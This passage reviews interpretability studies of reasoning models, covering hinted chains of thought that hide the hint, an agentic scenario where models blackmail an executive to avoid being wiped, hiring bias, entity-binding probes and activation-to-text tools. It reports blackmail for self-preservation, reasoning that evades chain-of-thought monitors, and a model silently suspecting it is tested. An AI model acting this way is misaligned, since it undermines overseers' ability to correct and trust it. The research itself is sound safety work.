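*Thought Branches* reports the full experiment. The team gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of the chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual,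 with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

However, the team had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. As a model receives more of any chain, it will tend to become more likely to give the answer that chain ends in, with or without a hint. It would have been useful to compare these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Other findings are better evidence for nudging. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less. In the forum post, the team reported that the sentences that most promoted the hinted answer tended to be ones that the hint had made more likely.

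A reader objected that much of a chain of thought may have no function, since cutting it short often leaves the answer unchanged, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues had found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The team agreed that on trivial questions, such as 2 + 2, the chain is probably just a habit from training. But they argued, and the reader accepted, that checking a hunch can be worthwhile even if it changes the answer in only 1% to 10% of similar problems.

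It is a good reply, but the percentages were only an example, and the team chose problems on which the answer varied, so its experiments can't show how often a chain matters. The type of model may matter too. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that on analytical and commonsense questions, distilled reasoning models, which learn from the output of a stronger reasoning model, rely heavily on their chains, while other reasoning models often use them to justify an answer they have already reached. Bogdan and his collaborators used a distilled model in their hint experiments and in the main experiments of *Thought Anchors*.

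If the nudging account is right, people who monitor chains of thought for deception may find no single lie. In informal tests, the team asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning. Weaker models found none, and even leading models often accepted the argument, although they could easily answer the question on their own. The team thought complicated schemes should be harder to carry out this way, because a model nudging its reasoning towards a hidden goal must recognise which steps serve that goal without working this out in writing.

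### Blackmail and ideas that come back

Macar and colleagues also studied a scenario from Lynch and colleagues' work on "agentic misalignment". A model plays Alex, an AI system at a company, and reads in the company's emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their chains of thought often include statements about survival. The team wanted to know whether these statements contribute to the blackmail.

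Removing a sentence once isn't enough to answer this, because the model may repeat the point later. The team therefore searched each new continuation for a sentence with a similar meaning, resampled from there if they found one, and repeated the process until the idea no longer appeared. They called the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They also calculated a stricter measure of importance, using only rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

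They tested 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. All types of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure, but planning sentences stood out under the stricter one. Statements about self-preservation had a stricter-measure importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in their probabilities. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

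The team concluded that these statements probably justify the blackmail more than they cause it, but called this a null finding and did not claim it was definitive. Another reason for caution is that removing a later statement doesn't remove a motive already introduced by the prompt or the model's earlier text. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and sentences earlier in the chain may already have mentioned survival.

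### Changing a model's reasoning

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues suspected that models ignore such sentences because they don't fit the surrounding text. They compared inserted sentences from several sources, all expressing things like doubt or ethical concern. To get the resampled sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a sentence with the intended meaning.

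In the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario, inserting sentences from elsewhere had little effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The team also checked whether each insertion affected the text immediately after it. The table shows the share that did not.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
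|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model ignored resampled sentences least often in the two decision scenarios but most often in mathematics, so their advantage depends on the task. They may also work better because they are more specific. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular plan, whereas "But I'm not sure" could appear almost anywhere.

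### Bias in hiring

The résumé study applied the idea of nudging to a more practical problem, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The team changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They used eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, generated 500 chains of thought for each version, and grouped sentences with similar meanings.

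Some groups of sentences had consistent effects. Sentences stating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model up to 7.5 percentage points more likely to answer yes. For one résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish reduced the chance of a yes by 5.9 points. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men also tended to be more favourable, though the correlation was only .25. Earlier researchers had found bias in the same direction.

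In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name. This figure may overstate how much the reasoning mattered, because the analysis used only whether a sentence appeared, and a chain can contain sentences that merely announce the verdict. The team noted that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always comes before a rejection but does very little to cause it.

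### The cost of resampling

Resampling takes a lot of computation. At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average chain in *Thought Anchors* needs about 14,400 rollouts, and the 20 chains, which cover ten mathematics problems, need about 288,000. If a typical rollout is half as long as a full chain, the total is roughly 600 million tokens. Macar and colleagues said that this makes resampling better suited to studying a model afterwards than to monitoring it in real time. In the résumé study, they reduced the computation by resampling only once per sentence and combining results across many chains.

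Receiver heads take much less computation to examine, but they are a poor substitute for resampling because their correlation with it is .22. Probes look more promising. Researchers have trained them to predict a step's importance from a model's activations, even before the model writes the next steps. The predictions don't simply reflect a step's length or position, and different models largely agree on which steps matter. Training a probe still requires example steps whose importance is already known, but the trained probe needs only the activations.

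## What has he worked on with Anthropic, and what is his role?

By April 2026, Bogdan was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives researchers funding and mentorship to work on AI safety. That month, *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) described how language models keep track of several characters at once. Bogdan's co-author, Jack Lindsey, leads an Anthropic team that studies topics such as introspection in language models. According to his profile on the MATS website, Lindsey also came from neuroscience and has a PhD from Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience.

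Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a full-time job offer, although more than 40% of the first cohort later joined the company, according to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's 2026 announcement. In May 2026, a paper by Bogdan and 19 others listed Anthropic as the only affiliation, and in July he was an author of another Anthropic paper. Neither paper gives his job title, and a shared affiliation could cover a fellow as well as an employee. His own profiles are older. He still described himself as a MATS scholar on LessWrong in October 2025, and his Bluesky profile listed the Duke post that November. The documents support calling him an Anthropic fellow as of April 2026 and a researcher affiliated with Anthropic as of May, but they don't show that he joined the staff.

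### Two characters on one token

A person who sees a red square and a blue circle knows which colour goes with which shape. A list of the features (red, blue, square, circle) would not capture this, because a blue square and a red circle would produce the same list. Joining features into the right objects is known as the binding problem. Bogdan had studied a similar problem in people in his research on relational memory.

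Language models have to bind features too. When a model reads "The square is red. The circle is blue", it can store "square" at the token "red". If it later needs the colour of the square, an attention head can attend to the token that carries "square". Earlier researchers had also found indirect schemes, in which the model marks both words as belonging to the first entity. In these schemes, each token carries information about only one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to know whether a token could carry information about two, and whether the model could use both.

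They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, and four sentences suggest the trait through the character's behaviour. George, for instance, watches raindrops run down windows and collects smooth stones. The researchers gave the prompts to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and recorded its residual stream in layer 45 at the full stop of every sentence.

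An ordinary probe looks for each trait in one direction in the activations. It would miss information if the model encoded "this character is brave" differently from "the last character was brave". Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, starting from an idea of Chris Olah's. It contains several classifiers, and each learns one way of encoding the traits, which they call a slot. At every full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of each character described so far:

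p(trait of character e) = softmax( Σₖ αₑₖ × zₖ )

Here zₖ is the list of scores that slot k gives to the 15 traits, and αₑₖ is that slot's weight when the probe predicts character e's trait. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. The probe learns the weights from the activations, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what each slot would do. They tested it on prompts not used in training and kept all the data from each prompt together, as Bogdan had recommended in his statistics post.

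They used four slots for the main analysis. One specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous one. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and did well on the previous one. It did worse on earlier characters, except for the first, whose trait it could still read far into the prompt.

Average accuracy rose from 29.7% with one slot to 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. The first two figures are close to what we would expect if the second slot mainly added the previous character. The probe makes 144 predictions per prompt, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. If it always got the current character right and guessed among the 15 traits for everyone else, it would score about 27%, rising to about 46% if it always got the previous character right too.

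The two slots encode the same traits differently. The correlation between their weights was only .11, so the direction for "this character is brave" barely predicts the direction for "the last character was brave". The researchers also used RSA to test whether traits that were similar in one slot were similar in the other, and found a correlation of .34. If one slot's set of traits were merely a rotation of the other's, this correlation would be close to 1, but noise in the probe's weights would also lower it. The evidence that the slots are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they organise the traits differently.

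The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots depended on the order of the characters, so the model had no permanent slot for either speaker's descriptions.

### What the model uses each slot for

Unlike Bogdan's earlier study of layers, *Slot Machines* also tested whether the model used the information the probe found. Bogdan and Lindsey changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed. In three of their four experiments, they used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

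In the first experiment, they gave the model a list of six characters, including Alice, Bob, Carol and David in that order, and asked who came after Alice. They also made a version with Alice and Carol swapped, so that the answer was David instead of Bob. They then copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the swapped list into the original. These sentences had the same words in both lists but followed different characters. The change pushed the model's answer from Bob towards David, which shows that the model had been using information about Alice in Bob's tokens. The effect was larger when they copied the keys, which attention heads use to find relevant tokens, than when they copied the values, which hold the information the heads retrieve.

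The model also used the prior-entity slot to detect when neighbouring characters had opposite traits. The researchers tested this with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, because patching could have copied the model's detection of the conflict along with the trait. If Bob was cool, they added the direction for "the last character was uncool" at the word "cool" and subtracted the direction for the last character's real trait. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. The effect appeared when they steered the input to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but not when they steered the keys and values.

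Testing both directions was a useful precaution because steering can simply disrupt a model. Steering the current-entity slot in either direction made the model more likely to report a conflict, so that result probably reflects general disruption.

The prior-entity slot had almost no effect on the model's answers to direct questions about a single character. When the researchers patched Alice's tokens from a version in which she was tall, the model became more likely to say that someone on the list was tall. Patching Bob's tokens from the same version made almost no difference, even though a probe could have read Alice's trait from them. The results were similar when the model had to name the tall character.

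The way attention works probably explains this. An attention head finds tokens by comparing a query with each token's key. A query for "this character is tall" will match poorly with a token that carries "the last character was tall", because the two directions are nearly at right angles. A probe doesn't have this problem, because researchers can train it to find whichever direction works. Ignoring the prior-entity slot may even help the model. Bob's tokens carry both his own name and Alice's height, so a head that mixed up the slots could lead the model to treat Bob as the tall one. The model can still get the right answer from Alice's tokens.

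The yes-or-no question gives clearer evidence that the model doesn't use the slot for direct questions. Alice's own tokens described her as something other than tall, so only the patched tokens in the list carried that trait, and the model still didn't retrieve it. In the naming test, the characters' own tokens still supported the original answer, so the result shows that the model relies on the current-entity slot when both are available, but it might use the other slot if it had nothing else.

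Bogdan and Lindsey compared this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain react to things they say they can't see. They acknowledged that the comparison risked making the model sound too human.

### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Usually a model can look up each character separately, but some sentences make this difficult. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To work out what Bob prepares, a model has to connect "food" with both Alice preparing and Bob consuming, and "drinks" with the reverse. Both sentences contain the same names and verbs, so a model that stores only an unordered list of them at "food" and "drinks" can't tell the two apart.

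The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and asked four questions about each. They supplied the start of the answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and checked which object the model wrote next. Guessing would score 50%. A model could reach 75% by remembering one connection for each object and guessing the other, so they didn't count scores below 75% as success.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets a model store one connection at each name.

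These comparisons support the idea that the difficulty comes from putting two connections on one token. But "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is also unusually worded, and the models' training data may contain few sentences like it. A comparison with an equally unusual sentence that needs only one connection per token would help separate the two explanations.

It isn't clear how the more successful models manage the task. They might combine each name and verb into a single pattern, or keep the pairs in separate slots. They might also avoid the problem by storing one connection at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

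None of the experiments tested chain-of-thought reasoning, the subject of Bogdan's work at MATS. A reasoning model could first rewrite the difficult sentence as two simple ones. It could also mention an earlier character again, which would bring that character back into the current-entity slot. The weakness may therefore matter less when a model can reason before answering.

Bogdan and Lindsey also suggest that slots could be involved in deception and in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both may require a model to represent what is true alongside what the user believes. If researchers could find slots for these beliefs, they might be able to detect when a user's opinion influences an answer that the model presents as its own. But the experiments were about characters' traits and didn't test beliefs, sycophancy or deception. Bogdan and Lindsey also found that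 the slot structure became less clear when one turn of a conversation described several characters. Real conversations often do this, so it is too early to assume the same slots would help detect dishonesty.

### Turning activations into words

Bogdan's other two papers with Anthropic came from larger teams. He is the sixth of 20 authors on the May paper and the eighth of 16 on the July paper. Both introduce ways to translate activations into words. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools because, as models improve, more of their thinking may be missing from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

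In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write a description of an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The first model received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

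The team used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. When it answered one in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. The descriptions also indicated that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. In a separate exercise, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

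The main limitation is that the descriptions can include false details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a false detail that fits the general theme may reduce the reward only slightly. The researchers therefore trust broad themes, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, more than individual details.

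*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for finding information that a model could put into words if asked. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. The team averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to find a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from how the model uses it in one particular text. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Together they make up a part of the activations that the team called the J-space.

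The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model relied on it for flexible reasoning. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes a test in which researchers asked the model how many legs an animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it.

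The team compared the J-space to the global workspace, which is part of a theory of how the brain makes information consciously accessible. In this theory, most processing happens in specialised systems, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once. People can then talk about that information and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues cite the slot finding as a parallel. They say the model can answer explicit questions using the current-entity slot but not the prior-entity slot, just as it can report information in the J-space more easily than information outside it. The parallel isn't exact, because "Who came after Alice?" is also an explicit question, and the model used the prior-entity slot to answer it, although only to find Bob's tokens. The parallel also doesn't establish that the current-entity slot is in the J-space and the prior-entity slot is outside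 it.

The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model connects them, a limitation closely related to Bogdan's work on binding. It also names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two words. For these reasons, and because practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

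Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but said the team had not fully demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also pointed out that Claude largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity and has no body or lasting memory of events. Anthropic says the experiments don't show whether Claude can have experiences. Neel Nanda, Bogdan's mentor at MATS, also wrote a commentary, for which he replicated some of the findings on an open model.
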